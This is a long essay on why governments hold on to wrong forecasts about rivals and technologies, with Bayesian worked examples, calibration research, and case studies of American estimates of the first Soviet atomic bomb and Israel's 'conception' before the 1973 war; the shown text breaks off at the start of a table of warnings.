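# How policymakers underestimate rivals and fast-moving technologies, and whether AI forecasts repeat the pattern

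## What a self-confirming forecast is and how to recognise one

Governments plan around forecasts of what their rivals can do and how fast a technology will improve. They keep some of these forecasts long after evidence against them appears. American intelligence officers expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials also overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" in its favour that did not exist. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) could err in either direction. They may concern how capable a rival or a technology is, how dangerous it is, or how fast it will change an economy, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

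It is hard to find out that a forecast is wrong when the forecast itself shapes what people do and whom they believe. This is hardest with intelligence estimates, because an estimate is an intelligence body's formal written judgement about something it cannot observe directly.

### Forecasts that affect their own test

A self-confirming belief survives because it leads people to act, or to judge evidence, in ways that keep it from being tested. For example, someone who thinks a restaurant is bad never eats there. Staying away has no effect on the food, but it keeps them from finding out whether they are wrong.

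A self-fulfilling forecast helps to cause the outcome it predicts. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the invented example of a solvent bank that is ruined when a rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He also mentioned two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms against the other's "offensive" moves until the expectation of war helps to bring one about. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, insists that the forecast must actually change the outcome. A teacher's high hopes for a pupil are self-fulfilling if they lead to better teaching and so to a better pupil, but not if the teacher only imagines the improvement. Biggs adds that the people involved usually miss their own part in the result and take it as proof that they were right all along.

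A self-negating forecast prompts action that stops it from coming true. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, if a radio station forecasts a jam on a bridge and enough drivers take another road, the bridge stays clear.

Results alone are therefore a poor guide to who forecast well. The bank rumour was false when it began but looks true afterwards, while the traffic warning looks like a false alarm even though it was sound. The restaurant opinion never produces a result to judge.

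### A false belief that fits every observation

Game theory has an exact version of the restaurant problem. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which every player makes the best choice given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the moves that players actually make. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be false. The players can repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their false beliefs.

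Levine gives a simple case in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* A government dislikes inflation but dislikes unemployment more, and it wrongly believes that low inflation causes high unemployment. It therefore keeps inflation high. Its beliefs about high inflation are correct because it sees high inflation every year, but it never sees low inflation, so it never discovers its mistake.

Careful statistics may not expose a self-confirming forecast. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) imagine two countries that normally grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its investment into the other. An agency that studies the record finds that a country gets a total benefit of 0 when it refuses and 3.3 on average when it grants a monopoly, so it concludes that monopolies are necessary. But if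 both countries refused at once, the investor would still invest, and each country would get 4. The agency draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with false beliefs that lead a government to try something. A government that thinks permanent inflation will bring a permanent boom can adopt the policy, watch it fail and drop it. Mistakes last longest when they keep people from trying an option. Risk and opportunity also matter, as the same economists argued in *Superstition and rational learning* (2006), using the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which settled some accusations by sending a person into a river. In their simplified version, a witness believes that the river drowns liars. She could test this only by lying and risking her life, and she may never testify again, so even a patient and rational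 person would not test the belief. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would be less likely to last, since some people commit crimes anyway and walk home unharmed.

Judgements of how an enemy would fight resemble the belief about the river, since only a war can fully test them. Forecasts of a rival's progress differ because the rival can settle the matter by testing a bomb or releasing a product, whatever anyone else believes. Until then, the absence of a bomb fits several forecasts equally well. A rival two years into its programme would have no bomb whether it needed four years or eight, but people who hold the longer forecast can easily take each quiet month as support for it.

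### Reading evidence in the light of a belief

Contrary evidence often does arrive, but people can interpret it in ways that preserve their belief. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and overvalue information that supports one's current hypothesis and to undervalue information against it. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report finding it in experiments with professional intelligence analysts. Researchers disagree about how general this resistance to evidence is. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, reviewed research in psychology and political science and found that newer studies tended to question the classic claim that people resist unwelcome information.

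The belief behind a self-confirming forecast often comes from mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as one's own side did or would. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Jervis (1968), cites a historian's account in which Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister in the late 1930s, wanted peace and could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from him.

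Jervis nonetheless defended the habit of fitting new facts to old beliefs. Facts mean little without a theory, no theory fits every fact, and a government that changed its mind at each odd report would have no policy. Scientists also fit new facts to old beliefs. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, but he put a question mark beside the observation and did not pursue it. The star was the planet Neptune. Most doubtful observations do not turn out to be undiscovered planets. Still, Jervis thought that decision-makers err more by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too easily.

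The discount they apply can greatly change what they conclude. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that a rival is years away from a weapon, or odds of 9 to 1. Three independent reports arrive, each five times as likely if the rival is close as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each report taken at full weight divides the odds by 5. Together they reduce the odds to 9 to 125, so the leader should now be only about 7% sure that the rival is years away.

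Suppose the leader gives each source only a 30% chance of being sound, because its report contradicts the belief. A sound source still has a ratio of 5. An unsound source would have sent the same report whether or not the belief was true, so its ratio is 1. The weighted average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 per report. Three reports then divide the odds by about 10.6, leaving the belief at about 46%.

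| Reports read | Belief that the rival is years away, reports at face value | The same belief, each source given a 30% chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 64% | 80% |
| Two | 26% | 65% |
| Three | 7% | 46% |

The 46% is right if the 30% reflects the sources' past record. But if the leader chose the 30% after seeing what the reports contained, the leader has counted the old belief twice, in the opening odds and in the low rating of sources that disagree. One way to recognise a self-confirming belief is therefore to ask whether its holders set their standard for a source before or after they read the report. Jervis similarly recommended deciding before events occur what evidence would count for and against a theory, so that people notice surprises.

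The timing of evidence matters too. Jervis proposed that people fit contrary information into their existing beliefs more easily when it comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once. In the example, one discounted report lowers the belief only from 90% to 80%. A leader who explains that report away and returns to 90% will treat the second as if it were the first, and can still be at 90% after reading all three.

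Agreement among leaders can look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose three leaders are each 90% sure. If each began at even odds and relied on separate evidence, their odds would multiply to 729 to 1, a combined confidence of more than 99.8%. If all three took their 90% from the same estimate, the combined figure is still 90%, because the second and third leaders add no evidence and share any flaw in the estimate. Similarly, three warnings that come from one informant count as one. Taken at face value, that one warning leaves the first leader 64% confident, instead of the 7% that three independent warnings would justify.

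Groupthink, the subject of a 1972 book by the psychologist Irving Janis, makes shared errors harder to catch, because members of a close group hold back their doubts to preserve agreement. In the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, described the resulting forecasts, which had plausible premises, valid logic and nearly unanimous support but turned out wrong because one premise was an untested assumption. Jervis wanted governments to employ people who argue for the unpopular view, preferably people who believe it. His example came from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, a sign of bulky but light cargo such as missiles. He argued that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely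 to notice this.

### How overconfident officials are

The leader in the example began at 90%, and real officials who give that figure are right far less often than it implies. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured officials' calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities they give to statements match how often those statements are true. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took a survey during courses at four Canadian, Norwegian, US and NATO military education institutions. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 judgements.

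Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Events that members of the public rated 95% likely in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for officials at the same level of confidence. Friedman also scored each person by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the truth, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and about two-thirds did worse than 0.250. Officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

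In the example, a leader who started at 57% and discounted the three reports just as heavily would end at about 11%, not 46%. Starting out too certain can distort a forecast as much as treating the evidence unfairly.

Friedman found that officials did better after reading briefly about the overconfidence of earlier participants. A randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes on the text and a graph of the results. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not see it (lower scores are better), and almost all of the gain came from greater caution. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than people who answered 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

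The study cannot show whether officials tend to underrate or overrate rivals, because being wrongly 90% sure that a rival is years away is just as overconfident as being wrongly 90% sure that it is months away. Friedman did find that participants leaned towards accepting whatever statement they were given. He gave some participants a statement, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and gave others its opposite. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. He suggests that this may contribute to threat inflation, the habit of attaching too much certainty to ambiguous signs of danger. But the tendency depends on the wording, so the same officials might put too high a chance on both "the rival will have the weapon by next year" and "the rival's programme will fail".

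These were also quick survey answers, without the drafting and argument that go into a formal estimate. Friedman himself cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts were not confident enough in their forecasts.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Historical cases can show the direction of an error, but anyone who studies them already knows how they ended. Knowing the outcome changes even how forecasters remember their own predictions. Lehner and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political analysts' memories of their forecasts shifted by 10% to 15% towards what had happened. An analyst who gave an event a 60% chance will probably remember 70% or more if it occurred.

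Hindsight also makes the people who were right look more open-minded than they were. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill, who saw the danger in Hitler early, fitted each ambiguous report into his existing theory much as Chamberlain did, though Churchill's theory was correct. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, a passage from Tetlock's work on forecasting, warns against answering "was it correct?" when the question was "was it reasonable?" It cites Jervis's later verdict that an American intelligence judgement had been both reasonable and wrong. A fair assessment of a failed forecast therefore has to start from what the people who believed it could have known and how they handled the evidence.

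The choice of cases can mislead just as badly. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, draw on Pearl Harbor, the Soviet satellite Sputnik and the attacks of September 11, among others. They describe how American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up before the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Such cases show how people come to dismiss a warning, but not how often dismissal is a mistake, because a list of surprises leaves out the dismissed warnings that came to nothing. If 95 of every 100 dismissed warnings were false alarms, a book about the other five would still make dismissal look reckless.

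Forecasts look more accurate when ordinary ones are counted along with the famous failures. Lehner and colleagues took 144 forecasts from ten documents, including the published judgements of two American intelligence estimates. Reviewers turned the wording into probabilities, and experts who had not seen the forecasts judged what had happened. Of the 34 events that the reviewers put at 80%, 28 (82%) occurred. The sample is small and comes mostly from commercial publishers.

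Self-negating forecasts complicate any such count, because a warning that prompted a government to act in time looks like a false alarm. Lehner and colleagues had heard analysts give this as a reason not to score forecasts. They thought it made scoring more necessary, because the harder a forecast is to judge, the more easily forecasters can remember it as better than it was.

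## American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had by then been estimating the date for almost three years, and its estimates had become less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates through the papers of the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA office responsible for the government's best judgement on the question.

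The first estimate, one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons dated 31 October 1946, predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 ORE thought a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951, and it declined to name a probable date. By 1 July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. President Truman received the same dates that month in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which described mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". ORE repeated them on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the test, ORE gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

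Steury describes the estimates as becoming "more precise but less accurate". The earliest date in the 1946 range was off by four months, while mid-1953, the "most probable" date in the 1948 estimate, was off by almost four years. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the forecast date also kept moving later. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and mid-1953 was also five years away when ORE chose it.

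The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American atomic programme, all agreed to the 1948 estimate. Their agreement gave little extra reason to trust it, because they were all endorsing the same paper.

### How the analysts arrived at 1953

ORE's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. The United States also had no agents in the Soviet Union, so the analysts relied on their own experience. One of them, Lowenhaupt, recalls in his memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the engineers usually worked out the shortest time a job could take and then added the likely delays.

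American analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on how long the United States had taken. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had tested their first bomb two years and seven months later, in July 1945. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. In 1948 and 1949 they assumed that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which moved the limit to about mid-1950.

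This part of the method worked better than its reputation suggests. The first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946, and the bomb followed two years and eight months later, within a month of the time the Americans had taken. With the right starting date, the American timetable would have given August 1949. Steury faults the method for leaving out Soviet advantages: published American information, espionage, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. Those advantages may explain how a much poorer country matched the American pace. But the analysts thought the Soviets could do so only "in the worst case", and their most probable date allowed three more years for delays.

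American analysts expected a shortage of uranium ore to cause much of the Soviet delay. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while some Soviet ore contained only 1% or 2%. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, oversaw a joint trust with Britain that bought up foreign supplies and, by Gordin's figure, held 97% of the world's known uranium. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, points out that low-grade ore takes longer to refine but is sufficient for a bomb. The shortage slowed the Soviets down, but much less than the analysts assumed.

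American analysts also assumed export controls were working. From April 1946 the United States blocked sales of vacuum pumps and other equipment useful for processing uranium. In March 1948 analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the expected date of the first Soviet bomb slipped to 1953, though no document he quotes gives it as the reason.

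Nobody had measured the effect of the controls. Lowenhaupt, who favoured them, called it "problematical" and noticed that they pushed Soviet-bloc factories into making more kinds of equipment themselves. Some goods also got past the controls. According to his earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a later investigation found that Soviet buyers working in the United States between 1946 and 1948 had bought about $3 million worth of goods apparently meant for the atomic programme, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Export controls on advanced chips raise the same question of whether a rival is short of equipment or has found another way to get it.

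By July 1948 the CIA had learned that Soviet ore reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its maximum forecast for the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, but it did not change its forecast date for the first bomb. That was arguably reasonable, since one bomb needs far less uranium than a stockpile and larger reserves would not necessarily bring it forward. For the same reason, low reserves were weak grounds for expecting the first bomb to come late.

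### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Signs that the ore figures were too low had been arriving since December 1946. That month a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a former I. G. Farben chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, and that trucks were taking it away in boxes for shipment to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt's section had been waiting for a lead like this. During the war the German firm Auergesellschaft had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor, and its leading uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, had since gone to work for the Soviets with his team.

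By mid-January 1947 further sources had confirmed the story. The Soviets wanted 30 tonnes of calcium a month, distilled to make it exceptionally pure. American companies produced 3 to 5 tonnes a year for non-atomic uses. The analysts looked for an innocent explanation, but no ordinary industry needed so much calcium of such purity. Makers of radio valves had bought about 5 tonnes a month of less pure calcium during the war, and the German railways had used calcium alloys in bearings. British intelligence made its own survey of non-atomic uses to be sure that the calcium was not a false lead.

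In July 1947 a source inside the plant obtained the papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. A German scientist who had interviewed for a job there had already reported that Riehl was producing uranium in quantity in the town. By the end of the year a laboratory in Iowa had tested samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for making reactor fuel. Interpreters also identified the calcium works in wartime aerial photographs, which Steury says confirmed the source's production figures.

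Thirty tonnes of calcium could produce 60 tonnes of uranium metal. In their June 1947 report, the analysts recognised that production on this scale implied two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, equal to that of two American reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tonnes of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tonnes of uranium in reserve, which a plant making 60 tonnes a month would have used up in less than four years. They concluded that the reserves could not support such a project and that the programme was going badly. The calcium order could equally have meant that the Soviet government knew where its uranium would come from. Lowenhaupt admitted that nobody considered this, which he called "hubris".

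Steury offers another explanation, that the analysts came from the sciences and were used to hard data, not reports from secret sources. This fits the case poorly because the calcium evidence included laboratory measurements and shipping records, while the ore figures were extrapolated from pre-war surveys. The analysts trusted the weaker numbers, perhaps because those numbers looked more scientific.

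Lowenhaupt recalls that he and his colleagues used the calcium figures from Bitterfeld in the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as they could work them out, so Burr is wrong to suggest that the plant was ignored altogether. The calcium figures kept conflicting with the ore figures. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium for 1,500 tonnes of uranium metal, but the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tonnes and the maximum at 1,320. In the spring of 1948 British and American officers planned to have an agent add boron, which stops nuclear reactions, to the calcium, but the plant stopped distilling before he could do it. These officers plainly believed that the calcium was going into a plutonium programme.

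Even taken at face value, the calcium was better evidence of how much the Soviets planned to build than of when they would test a bomb. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, a fifth of what the June 1947 report had inferred from the calcium. The purity requirements were a better clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld limits on impurities derived from theory. In February 1947 they were able to send more realistic limits because their pilot reactor had started at Christmas. The analysts thought the new limits came from experiments with a partial model of a reactor, so they dated the pilot reactor's start at least six months too late. They calculated their earliest date for a bomb by counting forward from that start, so this mistake accounts for most of the error in that date.

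The analysts also misread the purity requirements in another way. A reactor of this kind needs a material that slows down neutrons, either heavy water or very pure graphite. A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate called the supply of heavy water "the absolutely limiting factor" if the Soviets relied on heavy-water reactors alone, in which case they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviets had chosen graphite in 1946 because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Heavy-water reactors tolerate less pure uranium, so the strict limits at Bitterfeld suggested graphite. Lowenhaupt thought the analysts missed this because the Americans used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, and they assumed the Soviets might do the same, which is an example of mirror-imaging.

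### What leaders and scientists expected

Groves's estimates were much longer than ORE's. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets might need up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20, "more likely the latter". He based his view partly on what American industrialists told him. A DuPont manager who had worked on building an ammonia plant in Moscow recalled that the mechanics let the machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June 1945 executives of four companies that had worked on the Manhattan Project told a government committee how long the Soviets would take to copy their plants. The vice-president of Union Carbide said ten years for its uranium-separation plant at Oak Ridge, unless the Soviets obtained American knowledge. DuPont's president said at least four or five years for its plutonium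 works at Hanford, even if the Soviets had the basic plans.

Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014) calls Groves's conclusion a classic case of mirror-imaging. The Soviets did not have to copy everything the Americans had built, because their first bomb used plutonium. They did not test a bomb containing uranium from their own separation plant until 1951. The DuPont president's answer was close, and it concerned a plutonium plant, the only type the first Soviet bomb required. Groves nevertheless wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that even a complete set of American blueprints would not give the Soviets a bomb within ten years.

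According to Houghton, Truman thought that "those Asiatics" would never build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, doubted that the Soviets could do it because he believed that dictatorships stifle the independent thinking that new science requires. There was evidence for this. Nazi Germany had driven out many of its best physicists and failed to build a bomb, and the Soviet botanist Trofim Lysenko had used political backing to destroy genetics in his country. But Soviet physics was far healthier. Igor Kurchatov, who led the bomb programme, had built Europe's first cyclotron (a machine for nuclear research) in 1934, and Pyotr Kapitsa had spent more than ten years at Cambridge. A dictatorship could also force people and materials into one project regardless of the harm to everyone else. Gordin thinks Groves failed to allow for this. Bush conceded the point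 in a 1949 book but still expected "some years, perhaps quite a few", before both sides had large stocks of bombs, a forecast that a single test could not refute.

Some scientists came much closer. The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years at most to build a bomb. In September about 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, warned the government not to use the American timetable as a guide, because other countries now knew that a bomb would work. In November the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate to expect a Soviet bomb in three years.

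| Forecaster and date | Expected first Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | In three or four years at most | 2 to 14 months early |
| Langmuir, November 1945 | In three years | 9 months early |
| Groves, November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years late |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | In five years | About 2 years late |
| ORE, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
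| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | By January 1951 | About 16 months late |
| ORE, July 1948 | Mid-1953 "most probable" | Almost 4 years late |

The British committee also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium, but its date was two and a half years earlier than ORE's. The shortage alone therefore does not explain the 1953 estimate.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait. Groves knew how much of the world's uranium he controlled, while most outsiders did not. Knowing how hard the American project had been may also have made a Soviet one look less likely. Physicists could be wrong too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and in 1954 he admitted this was a bad guess. Gordin adds that the physicists who came closest were partly lucky.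 The industrial obstacles that Groves described delayed the Soviets most, and Stalin overcame them by force.

Houghton argues that the better forecasts had little influence because the scientists had lost favour by calling for international control of atomic energy. Nancy Gallagher, reviewing his later book in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), goes further. She suggests that Groves and others "manufactured" a consensus, because a slow Soviet programme strengthened their case for competing with Moscow instead of negotiating, and that they pushed out experts such as Oppenheimer who knew better. The motive is plausible, but Oppenheimer is a bad example, since his own 1948 forecast was as complacent as the official one. The Air Force also accepted the mid-1953 estimate, even though, according to Gordin, it had an interest in a short timetable.

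### Does the lack of evidence excuse the estimates?

The analysts had a hard job. Timothy McDonnell, another of the reviewers, points out that the Americans learned the truth about the German bomb programme only when their armies reached its laboratories and scientists, which was impossible in Stalin's Soviet Union. In 1946 ORE admitted that its forecasts of Soviet production were "at best educated guesswork" and listed the assumptions behind them. Atomic energy was not its main concern, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the subject.

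This is a good defence of the 1946 estimate, which gave a wide range and missed by only four months. It is a weaker defence of the later estimates, because a lack of evidence justifies a wider range but doesn't justify favouring the later end. Officials' confidence also grew faster than their knowledge. In a note of July 1949, eight weeks before the test, the State Department welcomed the first estimate in which "positive reliable intelligence" supported what had been educated guesses. Officials thought this estimate was cautious because, to keep military planners on the safe side, it assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

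After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the failure on estimates of uranium ore based "entirely on geologic reasoning". Although ORE misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have the bomb, it maintained throughout these years that Soviet moves, however threatening, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury considers that judgement vindicated.

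As a precaution, the government had also told the air force in 1947 to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lowenhaupt says early intelligence about the German scientists encouraged this decision. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. This was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had natural causes such as earthquakes.

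### Explaining the bomb away

Even with this evidence, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, suspected that a Soviet reactor had exploded, and Truman had doubts too. A panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer confirmed that it was a bomb, and Truman announced "an atomic explosion" on 23 September. Three weeks later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", counting from the earliest date in its estimate. The chairman then read out the estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

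Houghton argues that the Americans protected their low opinion of Soviet science by attributing the Soviet bomb to other causes. He counts six explanations that came up at the hearing, none of which was the ability of Soviet scientists, although Hillenkoetter did warn the committee against thinking that the Russians "are dumb or something". Politicians and newspapers pointed to spies and to the Smyth Report, an official American account of the bomb project published in 1945. The *New York Times* suggested that the Soviets had begun in 1939, which would mean that the bomb had taken them ten years rather than four. John Medaris, an American general who worked on missiles in the 1950s, recalled that until 1957 it was fashionable to credit Soviet achievements to captured Germans.

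Some of these explanations were partly true. Soviet scientists had started work on the physics during the war. Burr writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before ORE's most probable date. The Germans also helped, but more narrowly. Riehl's team made uranium metal and he won a Stalin Prize, but most of the German work on separating uranium was never used. Houghton is right that neither the spying nor the German help could have produced a bomb without capable Soviet scientists and engineers.

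His account fits politicians and the press better than it fits the CIA's analysts. In July 1950, five months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, the analysts still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, so they could hardly have been using spies to excuse their mistake.

In January 1953, just after leaving office, Truman went further than any of these explanations and told a reporter that he doubted the Soviets had the know-how to make an atomic bomb work. Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* quoted him as saying, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." His own administration had announced three Soviet atomic explosions. The congressional committee on atomic energy replied that a board of leading physicists had unanimously confirmed a weapon test. Stars and Stripes' *Eisenhower Silent on Whether Soviet Has Workable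 Bomb* (1953) reported that President Eisenhower left the answer to the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman's doubt was unusual, but he held it after seeing the evidence and announcing it himself.

In August 1953, seven months after his remark, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon, which gets part of its energy from nuclear fusion. The first American test had come only nine months earlier, and the Wilson Center describes the timing as another shock to the United States. It attributes this second surprise to old and scanty intelligence, an explanation that supports the analysts' defence more than Houghton's view.

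## Israel's belief in Arab weakness before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur. Syria sent 1,400 tanks against 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights. Five Egyptian divisions crossed the Suez Canal, where about 450 Israeli soldiers held 16 small forts. Israel recovered and ended the war with troops 40 kilometres from Damascus and 101 from Cairo, but it lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

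The American analysts who misdated the Soviet bomb had no agents in the Soviet Union, whereas Israeli intelligence had one close to Egypt's president. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Israeli intelligence also knew Egypt's plan of attack. But its officers explained away the signs of war with a belief that became known as "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, this belief held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

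### A belief taken from Egypt's own plans

The conception came largely from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's President Nasser. Around 1969 he offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and supplied scores of secret documents. After Nasser died in 1970, Marwan reported that the new president, Anwar Sadat, would not attack without Arab partners and a way to counter Israel's air superiority. Sadat wanted long-range Soviet aircraft that could hit Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv and so deter Israel from bombing Cairo.

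In 1971 this was a fair summary of Egyptian policy. An account in The Jerusalem Post, based on a book of Mossad material, confirms that until late 1972 Egypt thought it could not go to war without these weapons. Unlike General Groves's forecasts of the Soviet bomb, the conception therefore did not begin as mirror-imaging.

Israeli leaders also thought Israel was so much stronger that any Arab offensive would fail, so the Arabs would not start one for years. They were broadly right about who would win, but they underestimated how dangerous Egypt was. During 1972 Sadat settled on a limited war. His army would take some land across the canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and the shock would restart negotiations over the rest of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. He did not need long-range bombers for that. According to the Cairo Review (2023), Israeli intelligence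 also badly underestimated the anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles that Egypt already had.

By the end of 1972 Marwan was reporting that Egypt was leaning towards war without the missing weapons. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said he had passed on this change in strategy, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Minutes in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972* show that the two men disagreed at the time, though less sharply than their later dispute suggests. On 1 December Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero". Zamir thought Sadat would "make a small war", but he too expected local incidents rather than fighting along the whole canal.

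### Why a quiet spring proved little

The conception seemed to pass several tests. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December, but he put it off. In spring 1973 new reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, began preparing for war in an alert called Blue-White, while Zeira thought war unlikely. No war came, and in the usual account this raised Zeira's standing and made the people who had doubted him look like alarmists.

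Zeira's forecast for May was correct, but even if the conception was false, mobilisation could have deterred Egypt or Sadat could have chosen to wait. Suppose a minister was 80% sure of the conception in April, and that if true it ruled out war in May. If it was false and Egypt was preparing to attack, there might still be a 70% chance of no war that month. Under Bayes' rule, a quiet May should have raised the minister's confidence only to about 85%.

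The events of May 1973 may have been an even weaker test of Israel's assumptions. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), based on minutes from the time, disputes the usual account. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If Egypt had no plan to attack in May, the absence of war that month is not evidence that it was waiting for bombers or that mobilisation had deterred it.

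The article also argues that the conception had already collapsed in April, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt. Officials saw that these aircraft might meet the conception's condition about air power, shared their analysis with the White House and the CIA, and reviewed their war plans. The government then told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, which was when it came. By late September, military intelligence was again relying on the conception to dismiss reports of a coming attack.

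### The warnings of September and October

| Date in 1973 | Warning | How Israeli officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
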